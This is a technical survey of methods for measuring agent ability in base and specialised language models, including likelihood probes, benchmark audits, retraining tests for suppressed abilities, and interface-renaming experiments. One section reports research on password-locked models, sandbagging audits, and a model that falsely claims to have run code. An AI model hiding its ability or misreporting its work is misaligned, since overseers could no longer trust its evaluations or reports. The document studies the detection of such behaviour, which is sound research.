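Fewer bits per byte is better. Suppose the action at step 6 is 40 bytes long and one model divides it into ten tokens, giving eight of them a probability of 1/2 and two a probability of 1/16. The total loss is 8 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 16 bits, or 0.40 bits per byte. Another model might divide the same text into eight tokens with a total loss of 12 bits, or 0.30 bits per byte. Dividing by bytes makes the two results comparable even though the models use different tokens.

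The second probe, Patch MCQ, is a multiple-choice question. It shows the model the successful action beside three alternatives that other language models proposed at the same point and that failed the same tests. Because models often favour a particular answer letter, the researchers ask each question four times, rotating the options, and average the probabilities for each option o:

p̄(o) = ¼ · Σᵣ p(letter of o in rotation r).

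If the successful action averages 0.30 and the alternatives 0.27, 0.23 and 0.20, the model has answered correctly. Guessing would give 25 percent.

In the third probe the base model writes its own continuation. It takes over at the decisive step, has up to three steps to finish, and makes K attempts from each of N starting points:

prefix pass@K = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[at least one of the K continuations from point i passes the tests].

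Any method that gets a base model to produce usable actions is acceptable. In one study, researchers had to begin each tool call for the model and let it complete the rest. In a small trial, this raised the share of outputs that the harness could parse from 27 to 50 percent. They also found that an overloaded server could produce false zeros, because requests failed silently and looked like unsuccessful attempts. One model that had scored zero scored 0.347 when they ran it again.

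### Ranking ten base models

Yu and colleagues applied the probes to ten base models and compared the results with the SWE-bench Verified score of each model's post-trained release. The table shows Patch MCQ and prefix pass@16 on SWE-bench Verified trajectories. All figures are percentages.

| Base model | Whole task, one attempt | Patch MCQ | Prefix pass@16 | Post-trained release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
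| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.0 | 59.1 | 77.6 | 80.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.0 | 55.3 | 72.5 | 79.0 |
| Hy3-Preview | not reported | 58.3 | 70.4 | 78.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | not reported | 52.3 | 62.2 | 71.3 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0.0 | 55.8 | 68.4 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.2 | 52.4 | 57.2 | 69.2 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.0 | 49.8 | 50.0 | 60.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | not reported | 43.2 | 42.9 | 57.6 |
| Gemma-4-26B | not reported | 44.0 | 39.8 | 52.0 |
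| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.0 | 34.2 | 26.5 | 38.8 |

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. The headline values are 0.964 for bits per byte, using DeepSWE trajectories, and 0.903 for Patch MCQ and 0.988 for prefix pass@16, both using SWE-bench Verified trajectories. When all three use DeepSWE, with 32 continuations instead of 16, the values are 0.964, 0.867 and 0.951. With ten models, a rough 95 percent interval around 0.867 runs from 0.52 to 0.97.

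Ordinary coding tests were worse predictors of agent performance. HumanEval, which asks for short standalone functions, had a correlation of −0.394. Ten unrelated pairs of ranks would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about a quarter of the time, so this doesn't show that better HumanEval scores predict worse agents. RepoBench, which tests code completion across the files of a repository, had a correlation of 0.830.

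Formatting affects the likelihood probe too. The main results score only the content of the tool call, leaving out its brackets, labels and field names, although these remain in the model's input. On all three sets of trajectories, these scores agreed better with the post-trained ranking than scores that included the formatting. The difference was largest on SWE-bench Verified, where the decisive step often comes early. The researchers suspect that the prefix then contains too few tool calls for the model to predict the format, so unfamiliar punctuation makes its programming ability look worse than it is.

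### What a high rank correlation measures

A probe can rank models well without isolating the ability it is meant to test. When Yu and colleagues chose the option with the lowest bits per byte in each DeepSWE question, the ten models averaged 26.9 percent accuracy, barely above guessing. Models that gave more probability to the successful action generally became better agents, but they gave almost as much to actions that failed. Low bits per byte may therefore reflect familiarity with how coding agents write more than recognition of the right fix.

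The score also gives little indication of what a model will do. On SWE-bench Pro trajectories, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base scored 0.092 bits per byte. At that rate, a 500-byte action comes to 46 bits, so the model would write exactly that text about once in 70 trillion attempts. Yet with 32 attempts at each starting point of the same kind, it found at least one working continuation for 46.9 percent of them.

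Some of the correlation could come from differences between developers, since a laboratory that builds a strong base model probably also has good post-training methods. To remove this difference, the NVIDIA group fine-tuned three of the base models identically. The models then scored 28.5, 53.1 and 61.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified. All three probes ranked them correctly when built from SWE-bench Pro trajectories, but bits per byte and Patch MCQ each put one pair in the wrong order when built from DeepSWE. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so even a perfect match is weak evidence.

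Singhal and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the probes, found them less useful for comparing versions of one model. Bits per byte at the decisive steps of DeepSWE runs fell from 0.171 to 0.140 over 500 billion tokens of midtraining. But none of the measures they tried, including this one, tracked results after fine-tuning closely enough to guide their choices, so they relied on short fine-tuning runs instead. Ranking ten models whose final scores range from 39 to 81 percent is much easier than choosing between two training recipes a few points apart.

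None of this affects the more direct evidence in the pass@16 column, which doesn't depend on the rank correlation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base solved no whole tasks, but it produced a working fix from 77.6 percent of the starting points, so its zero score can't mean that it was unable to write working fixes.

### APTBench and the audit of its questions

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) turns agent tasks into questions for base models. It has almost 6,000 questions about software engineering and web research, drawn from successful trajectories and other records of real work. In some, the model reads the first steps of a run and chooses the next plan, while in others it must write the exact next command. Most prompts begin with three solved examples (few-shot prompting) so that the model can copy the answer format.

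A model can score a misleading zero even with few-shot examples. GLM-4.5 wrote the next command correctly in 0.00 percent of questions about fixing software issues, while the smaller GLM-4.5-Air did so in 27.0 percent. GLM-4.5 could write commands, since it had the best score of all 14 models on commands for setting up software. The issue-fixing questions are much longer, which may have caused the failure.

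Yu and colleagues later audited 1,682 of the multiple-choice questions and judged 727 (43.2 percent) invalid because the official answer was wrong or not the only right one. In one question, two options had identical text but only one counted as correct. Such overlap is likely in the planning questions, because Qin, Xi and colleagues took the wrong options from later steps of the same trajectory, and agents often repeat a plan. The proportion of invalid questions ranged from 27.2 percent for choosing a patch to 90.5 percent for handling set-up errors. The exact figures deserve some caution, because the audit used automated review and the auditors were proposing a rival test.

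Even so, APTBench ranks the ten base models about as well as Patch MCQ does. Its software average has a correlation of 0.879 with post-trained SWE-bench Verified scores, and its web-research average has a correlation of 0.903. One component, which measures word overlap between a model's answers and reference answers to research questions in Chinese, reaches 0.988, equal to the best result for prefix pass@K. It is hard to see how this component could measure software repair specifically. Many different tests probably reflect general quality when the ten models range from 26 billion parameters to a trillion or more.

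### Running base models on whole tasks

*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang et al., 2026) shows that some base models can complete whole agent tasks without any change to their weights. Its method, ASAP, presents the run as a document for the model to continue. It formats reasoning as ordinary text under headings, marks commands and their output with simple tags, and supplies the first three steps from an instruction-tuned model's run. If the model submits before editing anything or repeats an action, the harness gives it one hint for each kind of mistake.

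Six base models then solved 4 to 39 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks in a single attempt, depending on the model and harness. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, the exception in the NVIDIA experiment, scored 34.2 percent in one harness and 39.2 percent in another. The researchers did not try ASAP on the five models that had scored zero, so those models might still fail with it. The table shows two models' scores on 100 of the tasks as the researchers varied the format and the number of supplied steps.

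| Format | Steps supplied | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (%) | MiMo-V2.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON throughout | 3 | 4.3 | 14.7 |
| Headings and tags | 3 | 33.0 | 42.0 |
| Headings and tags | 1 | 27.7 | 32.0 |
| Headings and tags | 0 | 24.0 | 28.0 |

The Qwen model succeeded almost 90% less often with JSON, a strict data format common in tool calls. The supplied steps helped, but both models solved about a quarter of the tasks without them. The researchers supplied no more than three steps because longer prefixes began to reveal parts of the solution.

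These choices can change how large the effect of fine-tuning appears. When Qin, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen model on 70,000 examples, it scored 37.5 percent. Fine-tuning seems to have added 33 points when compared with the JSON baseline. Compared with the better format, it added about 13 points without supplied steps and 3 points with them. The last comparison somewhat understates the effect of fine-tuning, because the untuned model was given steps at the start.

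### Agent data in pretraining

A base model that can act may have learned to do so from agent trajectories in its pretraining data, which would make later agent data seem to contribute less. Yu and colleagues think Qwen3.5's 20.2 percent probably reflects familiarity with agent formats more than coding ability. In *GAMEGO*, the same base model, run as a coding agent before any fine-tuning, produced a playable game for at least 110 of 124 requests, which is another sign of this familiarity. Neither result shows what the pretraining data contained.

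Qin, Huang and colleagues could examine the question more directly because they trained a 30-billion-parameter model themselves. They tested it with ASAP at successive stages of pretraining. After the second stage, which included questions and instructions but no agent trajectories, 97.1 percent of its tool calls were valid, yet it solved only 10.2 percent of tasks. After the third stage, which introduced trajectories, it solved 27.3 percent, and the share of runs that produced a usable patch rose from 36.3 to 63.9 percent.

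This model therefore did not need training on agent trajectories to make valid tool calls, although the ASAP prefix showed it the format. The later gain is harder to attribute because the third stage also extended the training context from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. A model that can use more of a run's history should edit and test more effectively, even if it learned nothing from the trajectories. Training with the longer context but without the trajectories would separate the two effects.

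Training on agent data can also raise scores on the tests meant to measure a base model's potential. In *Youtu-LLM* (2025), midtraining on agent data raised APTBench scores by more than 6 percent, and most agent benchmarks also improved after post-training. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) trains its model on some trajectories and tracks it by its bits per byte on held-out ones. Held-out tests exclude memorised answers, but the model still gets used to the way agents write. A good score may predict a good agent without measuring what the model could do before it saw agent data.

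### Exploration before the decisive step

The decisive-step probes give almost no information about curiosity. By the time the base model takes over, another agent has listed the directories, chosen which files to read and often made part of the fix. In the sampling probe, the prompt also includes a line stating that the investigation is complete and asking for an edit. The NVIDIA group added this line because, without it, base models tended to keep exploring or to write a script that reproduced the bug. That tendency might interest someone studying exploration, but it interfered with measuring repair.

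ASAP leaves more of the exploration to the model. Qin, Huang and colleagues searched 24,000 runs for attempts to use the internet and found 144, of which 17 seemed to be looking for an existing solution. This shows that the six base models rarely looked for answers outside the repository, but it doesn't show how they would respond to an answer placed in front of them.

The planted-solution experiment that Engländer and colleagues ruled out now looks feasible for base models that work under ASAP. Researchers could plant a solution file, supply a prefix that ends with the directory listing, and compare how often the model opens the file in its next few steps before and after fine-tuning. The prefix should not show an agent opening every file it sees, since a base model would probably continue the pattern. Repeating the runs with an irrelevant file in the same place would show how often the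 model opens files indiscriminately.

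## Small amounts of retraining as a test for hidden ability

A model can score near zero on a task it still has the ability to do. One way to check is to train the model slightly further. If a little training on unrelated content restores the behaviour, earlier training probably suppressed the ability without removing it, because so little training is unlikely to have taught it from scratch. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) used an early form of this test, called reverse fine-tuning, to revive a capability.

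Quick recovery after a small amount of retraining is stronger evidence that an ability was suppressed if a model that never had the ability would learn it slowly from the same training. Suppose suppression and absence are equally likely beforehand, and 95 percent of models with a suppressed ability recover quickly. If only 5 percent of models without the ability learn it as fast, a quick recovery makes suppression 95 percent likely. If half of them do, the probability of suppression is only 66 percent.

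### The Goedel-Prover experiment

Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, applied the test to Goedel-Prover-V2, a model that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on about 1.8 million formal-mathematics examples and then applied reinforcement learning on Lean data. The results below are for the version before reinforcement learning, unless stated otherwise.

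Specialisation almost eliminated tool use. Accuracy fell from 89.4 to 4.6 percent on the "non-live" part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments.

To retrain the model, the researchers needed examples that combined tool use with good proofs, which neither Qwen3-32B nor Goedel-Prover could produce alone. They had Qwen3-32B work on Lean problems with a tool that searches Lean's library for relevant theorems. They kept its reasoning and searches, discarded its proof, and had Goedel-Prover write a new one. This raised the share of proofs that compiled from 0.46 percent to 21 percent. They then kept only the examples whose proof compiled and used a retrieved theorem.

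Training on 100 of these traces raised function-calling accuracy to 83.8 percent, recovering 93 percent of what the model had lost. The traces used only the theorem search tool, whereas the test covers functions for things like weather, databases and file systems.

| | Qwen3-32B | Goedel-Prover | +100 traces | +1,000 | +18,000 | +120,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling, non-live (%) | 89.4 | 4.6 | 83.8 | 83.5 | 80.2 | 77.2 |
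| Correct abstention (%) | 80.0 | 95.8 | 21.7 | 36.3 | 49.2 | 67.1 |
| Average of the two rows above | 84.7 | 50.2 | 52.8 | 59.9 | 64.7 | 72.2 |
| Multi-turn tasks (%) | 63.5 | 0.0 | 17.5 | 27.5 | 9.5 | 2.0 |

The version that had also undergone reinforcement learning started higher, at 18.1 percent on function calling, and reached 85.8 percent with 100 traces. The reinforcement learning used only Lean data, so if nothing else changed between the two versions, some function calling returned without any tool-use examples. That would be good evidence that the ability had been suppressed. Chung and colleagues do not investigate why this version started higher.

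Retraining also helped with theorem proving. On ProofNet, a set of 186 undergraduate-level problems, the specialised model solved 40 (21.5 percent) with 32 attempts at each. It solved 48 (25.8 percent) after training on 100 traces and 52 (28.0 percent) after training on either 1,000 or 18,000. On MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, its score fell from 84.0 to 82.0 percent with 100 traces but rose to 85.3 percent with 18,000.

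The retrained model could look theorems up and the earlier one could not, so the ProofNet gain isn't evidence of a hidden ability to prove theorems. In 36 of the 48 solved problems, a successful proof used a theorem that the specialised model never wrote in its attempts without the tool. Many of these theorems were probably helpful but not essential, because the model had already solved 40 problems without them.

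Chung and colleagues also tried merging, which blends the weights of the specialised model with those of Qwen3-32B. As the share of Qwen3-32B increased, the merged model began calling tools again, but its theorem-proving scores dropped substantially, so retraining was the better way to restore tool use. Merging also can't test for hidden ability, because it puts back weights from a model that can call tools.

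### Partial recovery

Correct abstention in the table means making no call when none of the available functions fits the request. Goedel-Prover scored 95.8 percent only because it hardly ever called anything. After training on 100 traces, it abstained correctly in 21.7 percent of these cases, compared with 80.0 percent for Qwen3-32B. The researchers suggest that it learned to call a tool whenever one was available, because every trace included a tool call.

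If both kinds of accuracy count equally, the 100 traces raised the average only from 50.2 to 52.8 percent. The model regained the skill of choosing the right function and filling in its arguments, but not the judgement of when to call one. The average also keeps rising up to 120,000 traces, so Chung and colleagues' statement that recovery levels off at about 100 examples applies to making calls, but not to deciding whether to make one.

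Scores on multi-turn tasks, which are closer to agent work, recovered much less, reaching 27.5 percent at best and falling to 2.0 percent with 120,000 traces. A researcher who tested only on these tasks could have concluded that specialisation had destroyed most of the ability.

### How small and unrelated the training was

The researchers selected the 100 traces rather than sampling them at random. They removed traces with trivial searches and favoured those with several searches, varied queries and more retrieved theorems in the final proof. The result therefore shows the effect of retraining on 100 carefully chosen examples.

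The researchers repeated the smaller sets of examples more often to keep the total training roughly comparable. The model went through the 100 traces 128 times (12,800 presentations, or 50 batches of 256), the 1,000 traces 32 times (125 batches) and the 18,000 traces once (70 batches). The comparison therefore shows that function calling needed little variety in the examples, but it doesn't show how little training would have been enough. Still, 12,800 presentations is less than 1 percent of the 1.8 million examples used for specialisation, which supports the researchers' interpretation.

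The content was less unrelated than it first appears, because the tool calls in the traces came from Qwen3-32B. The specialised model was therefore partly learning to imitate a model it was derived from. The call formats may also be more similar than Chung and colleagues suggest. They describe XML-style calls in training and JSON in the test, but the prompt they print specifies a JSON object, containing the function's name and arguments, inside a pair of tags.

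This similarity could matter a great deal. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) studied models that had been through unlearning, training meant to make a model forget chosen material. In one comparison, further training on text about the same topic restored nothing even after many steps, while text with a similar sentence structure restored the forgotten keywords after a few. If relatedness is judged by sentence structure, a search for a theorem may be closely related to a request for the weather.

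Chung and colleagues argue that if specialisation had erased tool calling, recovery would grow linearly with the amount of retraining data and would not transfer to another call format, and the model would show no remaining awareness of tools. The first prediction doesn't follow, because a model can learn a simple new skill quickly and then level off. The second is weaker because both formats use JSON, so a newly learned skill could also transfer between them. On the third, they report that merged models mention tools well before they can call them, but those models contain some of Qwen3-32B's weights, which may be the source of that awareness.

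The case for suppression is still fairly strong, mainly because Qwen3-32B could call tools before specialisation. That information is missing for most near-zero controls. But the study has no comparison with a model that never learned to call tools. *Compared to What?* (2026), which examines tests for forgotten knowledge, recommends reporting a model's behaviour only alongside such a reference. If the same 100 traces also raised the reference model to about 80 percent, the recovery would show only that function calling is quick to learn.

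### Forgotten facts

Facts make a cleaner test than skills, because a model can't work out one invented person's birthday from another's. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on biographies of 100,000 fictional people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100 to about 10 percent.

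The researchers then retrained the model on questions about half of the original material and tested it on the other half. Even at the end of the second task, accuracy on that other half recovered to 96 percent. The retraining data did not contain those answers, so the model must have kept them. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting, and distinguish a model's knowledge from its "task alignment", its ability to apply that knowledge to a task.

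Their example from safety training is less conclusive. Training on ten examples reduced a chat model's safety score from 100 percent to 0, and training on ten refusals for ten epochs restored it to about 99 percent. Refusing is a general habit, so the ten refusals could have taught it again. As in the Goedel-Prover experiment, the original model wrote the examples used to restore the behaviour.

Forgetting can also be partly spurious and partly real. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that training on new facts can shift the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction. This hides the old facts but leaves the differences between them mostly intact. In some settings the shift later reversed and recall partly returned without any retraining on the old facts. Meanwhile, changes specific to each fact accumulated and slowly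 erased some of the facts.

Palit and colleagues studied factual recall in a pretrained language model with one billion parameters. Removing the strongest direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. This test avoids a weakness of retraining because it gives the model no new examples to learn from. But tool use may not behave the same way as factual recall.

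### Models with deliberately hidden abilities

Another way to check the test is to apply it to models whose hidden abilities are known. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the better performance by fine-tuning without the password.

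On tasks with long answers, training on a single good demonstration for many epochs was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one locked subject often unlocked others, but training on a subject that wasn't locked worked poorly. Retraining on unrelated content makes a successful recovery more convincing, but it is also more likely to fail when the ability is present.

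The amount of data needed to unlock a hidden ability also depends on how it was hidden. In a small artificial task, unlocking models that had learned the password rule from the start took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that had learned it in later fine-tuning. Goedel-Prover resembles the second case, since it lost an ability that Qwen3-32B already had.

The test can also give false positives. In a later study, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors looked for models that concealed their ability. Training on one example exposed the hidden performance, but it also raised an ordinary model's score on one set of tasks by 10 percentage points. A gain of that size over a near-zero control would look impressive, even though a model with no deliberately hidden ability can produce it.

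### Telling elicitation from quick teaching

Fast learning has at least two explanations. The model may already have the whole ability and need only to be shown which behaviour the task requires. If it has eight plausible ways to respond, a single well-chosen example can identify the right one. Alternatively, the ability may be new but have few parts.

Donoway and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with the coupon collector's problem. If a skill has m parts and each example demonstrates one at random, seeing every part takes m × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) examples on average. That is about 72 examples for 20 parts and about 7,500 for 1,000 parts. A hundred traces could therefore cover every part of a small new skill. Calling functions may be such a skill for a model that already reads instructions well.

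A dose–response curve, which shows performance at increasing amounts of training, gives more information than a single result. If training elicits an ability the model already has, the curve should rise steeply at the smallest doses and then flatten. If training teaches a skill with many parts, performance should improve little at first, then rise more steeply once the examples cover enough of the parts. Chung and colleagues' smallest dose was 100 traces, and function-calling performance had levelled off by then. Their results omit the part of the curve that would best distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching one.

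Donoway and colleagues measure the information a model takes from its training data with excess description length,

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n·L,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model first trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L is the finished model's average loss on new ones. In a made-up elicitation case, the first example costs 8 bits and every later one costs 1 bit, as do new examples after training. EDL is then 7 bits however many examples follow. In a made-up teaching case, ten examples leave the loss at 8 bits. With 100 examples, the loss averages 6 bits during training and ends at 4, and with 1,000 it averages 2 and ends at 1.

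| Training examples | Elicited: EDL per example (bits) | Taught: EDL per example (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 1 |

EDL per example falls from the start when training elicits an existing ability, but rises before it falls when training teaches a new one. Learning an output format can also cause an early drop that looks like elicitation, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer. For tool calls, that would mean scoring the choice of function and its arguments but not the surrounding punctuation.

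*Bits That Count* reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. Donoway and colleagues describe an experiment in which teaching a model a skill beforehand made a later task look like elicitation and reduced the information needed for that task by a factor of 10 to 100. This supports the measure, but the boundary is a matter of degree, because a model that has nine-tenths of an ability will also learn the rest quickly. *Compared to What?* raises the possibility that relearning is fast because the weights are still close to the old solution, even when tests of the model's internal activity no longer detect the knowledge.

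Retraining can also be kept small by limiting how many parameters it may change. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) developed this idea into a test with controls in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They trained a random fraction of the adjustable parameters on examples of a behaviour, then divided the resulting score by the score from training all of them.

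Kane and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run code. When they trained 5 percent of its parameters, this ratio was 0.64 for false claims about running code and 0.00 for two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in the model, lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs. The difference appeared only at intermediate numbers of parameters, because the model learned nothing with too few and every behaviour with all of them. The comparison is imperfect because safety training may make the model resist those two behaviours in particular. In another model, they tested more neutral controls, such as answering in Greek, and again found that the existing behaviour needed fewer parameters. They have not established how often the method gives false results.

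### Applying the test to a general-only control

Engländer and colleagues could apply this test by training their general-only control on 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 successful trajectories from a domain that their benchmarks don't cover, and giving the untuned starting model the same training. Keeping the number of updates constant would show the effect of more varied examples, and a second series could vary the number of updates while keeping the examples constant. Another copy, trained equally long on additional general data, would show whether any further training has the same effect.

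If the starting model scored well and retraining on a few trajectories returned the control to that level, the general data had probably suppressed an existing ability. If both models started near zero and improved quickly, the ability might have been hidden in both or quick to teach. Telling these apart would require a comparable model without earlier agent training, which may be hard to find. Slow improvement would suggest that the retraining taught a new ability, although the multiple-choice results show that a hidden ability can also take hundreds of examples to recover.

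The researchers could also remove the strongest direction from the weight changes that the general data produced. If the control then succeeded again, it must have kept the ability, because this edit contains no demonstrations. Continued failure would be inconclusive.

Training on the existing task data may already count as a small amount of retraining. AppWorld-SFT recovered most of the in-domain gain on Terminal-Bench. If its training trajectories averaged about 30 turns, like the teacher's successful AppWorld runs, it trained on only about 530 of them, twice each. The starting model may already have had much of the ability, or it may only have needed to learn the basics of working in Terminus.

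In a test of curiosity, the retraining trajectories should contain no unexpected files, so that they can restore basic competence without demonstrating the behaviour being tested. The researchers could then measure how often the retrained control uses the planted solutions it discovers. As with base models, they would need irrelevant files for comparison, especially since retraining Goedel-Prover restored tool calls but not the judgement of when to make them.

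## Changing the interface while keeping the task

Engländer and colleagues' task-trained models scored higher than the near-zero control, but some of that gain may be because they learned which names and formats Terminus accepts, rather than how to do the tasks.

An agent fine-tuned in an online shop learns to write "click" followed by the label of a button. It may have learned what clicking does, or only that the word "click" usually comes next. Its score will be the same in both cases as long as the action keeps its name. If researchers rename the action "press" and explain this in the prompt, an agent that reads the instructions can still do the task, while one that depends on the old word will fail.

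### The PIPE procedure

Gu and colleagues built this test into a procedure called PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation). A small program between the agent and the environment replaces the action names in the prompt and in the environment's replies. It translates the new names in the agent's calls back to the originals before passing the calls on, and rejects as invalid any call that uses an original name. The tasks, the effects of each action and the action descriptions stay the same.

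Each environment has two renamed versions. One uses synonyms, so in a shop "search" becomes "find" and "click" becomes "press". The other uses meaningless symbols such as z1 and z2. Several reviewers checked that the synonyms kept the original meaning and made no action easier or harder to understand.

The researchers applied PIPE to 16 environments, six from a benchmark called AgentBench and ten from another called AgentGym. If s₀ is an agent's score with the original names, s₁ its score with synonyms and s₂ its score with symbols, the average change is

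Δ = (s₁ + s₂)/2 − s₀.

A negative Δ means that renaming lowered the score. (An earlier definition in the paper has the opposite sign, but the results use this one.)

The procedure renames much more in some benchmarks than in others. In AgentGym's version of the ALFWorld household, it replaces 13 commands, such as "go to" and "take". In AgentBench's version, it replaces only the labels THOUGHT and ACTION, which introduce the agent's reasoning and its move.

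### What happened to trained and untrained agents

The largest drops were on WebShop, among the AgentLM models that Zeng and colleagues had trained. AgentLM-14B fell from 61.2 to 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols, and AgentLM-70B fell from 50.2 to 2.3 with synonyms and 0 with symbols. Most of the AgentLM training data was ordinary conversation, which evidently did not prevent these drops. On a database task, AgentLM-70B fell from 42 to 2 with synonyms and 13.3 with symbols, but the smallest AgentLM improved from 24 to 31.7 and 27, respectively.

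Gu and colleagues also tested three OpenAI models on AgentBench for comparison, none of which had trained on these trajectories. GPT-3.5 scored higher on WebShop after either renaming. GPT-5-mini's score barely changed with synonyms, from 36.2 to 34.2, but fell to 1.3 with symbols. Meaningless symbols can therefore make a model fail even if it hasn't trained on these trajectories, so AgentLM's collapse with synonyms is the better evidence that it depends on names. The researchers did not test Llama 2, AgentLM's starting model, so these results can't establish that fine-tuning caused the dependence.

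The AgentGym experiments can test whether fine-tuning caused the behaviour, because they compare two Qwen3 and two Gemma 3 models before and after fine-tuning on AgentGym trajectories. Across the four models and ten environments, Δ averaged −1.9 points before fine-tuning and −8.1 afterwards. Individual untuned scores changed more than this average suggests. For instance, Gemma 3 4B gained 25 points on a movie-database task, but that test has only 20 questions.

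With the original names, fine-tuning raised the score in 22 of the 40 combinations of model and environment. In 16 of those 22, the fine-tuned model still scored higher than its untuned version when both had to use the new names.

The failed runs suggest that the rest was lost because the fine-tuned agents kept using the old command names. On SciWorld, the fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B used old names about 13 times per task when synonyms replaced the commands and 14 times when symbols did, whereas the untuned model almost never used them. In one WebShop run, a fine-tuned agent kept writing "click" even though the environment's replies marked the action as invalid and gave "press" as the correct command.

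In the other 18 combinations, fine-tuning lowered the score even with the original names. Qwen3-14B solved all 25 Maze tasks before training but only 32 percent afterwards, although the training data included 215 Maze trajectories. Its score on Wordle, a word-guessing game, fell by the same amount. Names had little to do with this, since the untuned model still solved every Maze task after either renaming. The fine-tuned model's Δ on Maze was −10, which does not include the 68 points it had already lost. Gu and colleagues do not explain the loss. Imitating short demonstrations may have replaced the longer reasoning that Qwen3 normally uses, but nobody has tested this.

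### Splitting a gain in two

Four scores are enough to estimate how much of the gain from fine-tuning depends on the original names. Let U and T be the scores of the untuned and fine-tuned models with the original names, and U′ and T′ their average scores with the new names. The whole gain is T − U, and the gain that remains after renaming is T′ − U′. The interface share is the first minus the second.

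On SciWorld, fine-tuning raised Gemma 3 4B's score from 48.3 to 82.2 with the original names, a gain of 33.9 points. With the new names, it raised the score from 41.8 to 52.1, a gain of 10.3 points. By this estimate, about 30 percent of the gain carries over to new names. The table repeats the calculation for all four models in three environments.

| Gain from fine-tuning (points) | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
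|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, original names | 57.4 | 70.5 | 75.7 | 79.3 |
| WebShop, new names | 49.0 | 64.2 | 68.6 | 73.3 |
| SciWorld, original names | 33.9 | 46.0 | 26.1 | 26.6 |
| SciWorld, new names | 10.3 | 21.1 | 10.3 | 9.2 |
| ALFWorld, original names | 23.0 | 23.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| ALFWorld, new names | 1.5 | −3.8 | −12.5 | −7.0 |

When the names change, 85 to 93 percent of the WebShop gains remain, compared with 30 to 46 percent of the SciWorld gains. Almost none of the ALFWorld gains remain, and three of the four fine-tuned models do worse there than their untuned versions.

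Gu and colleagues suggest that agents learn what actions mean when there are few actions and many examples, and memorise the actions' names when there are many actions and limited data. SciWorld has 26 commands and WebShop has two. But AgentLM collapsed on WebShop with the same two actions, after training on 351 WebShop trajectories, compared with 3,930 for the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. The amount of data may therefore matter more than the number of actions, though the models also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

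The split is approximate, partly because it depends on the baseline. Comparing the fine-tuned Gemma model's 52.1 with the untuned model's original 48.3 leaves a surviving gain of only 3.8 points, or 11 percent. The surviving gain may also depend on the interface, since PIPE changes action names but not the order of arguments or the wording of the environment's replies. And because errors compound over a long task, an agent that knew the task could still lose most of its score by occasionally using the old names.

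The part that does not survive a change of interface can therefore include real skill. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, repeated the WebShop test on the smallest AgentLM, whose average reward fell from 78.9 to 5.5 when "search" and "click" became "find" and "press". They then trained a copy of the model to make the same choices under neutral names as the original made under the familiar ones. The copy learned only from the original model's behaviour, and it scored 76.0 with "find" and "press". This recovered almost all of the lost reward, so the original model must have had the skill to shop but been unable to apply it under the new names.

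Even the unmodified model scored 75.7 when Tajdini and colleagues gave the actions neutral names such as function_01. This is hard to reconcile with the 2.4 that Gu and colleagues report for the same model with the names z1 and z2. The two groups' test setups differ, since the model also scored much lower with the original names in Gu and colleagues' earlier study (55.2). But one set of meaningless names lowered the score by 3 points and another by 53, so a single renaming can't give a reliable estimate of the interface share.

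### Renaming when the score is already near zero

If an agent already scores zero, its score can't fall when the names change. Agent-FLAN scored 0 on AgentBench's ALFWorld with the original labels, 5 with synonyms and 0 with symbols, giving a Δ of +2.5. All the scores in that environment are multiples of 5, which suggests 20 tasks, so the apparent improvement is one success in 40 runs.

Gu and colleagues observe that renaming often affects Agent-FLAN less than AgentLM, which would fit the aim of Agent-FLAN's developers to separate format from reasoning. Much of this apparent robustness comes from environments where Agent-FLAN scores below 10. On WebShop, it falls from 46.1 to 13.6 with synonyms and to 0 with symbols. The database task is better evidence of robustness, because Agent-FLAN starts at 28.3 there and scores 29.3 with synonyms and 26.3 with symbols.

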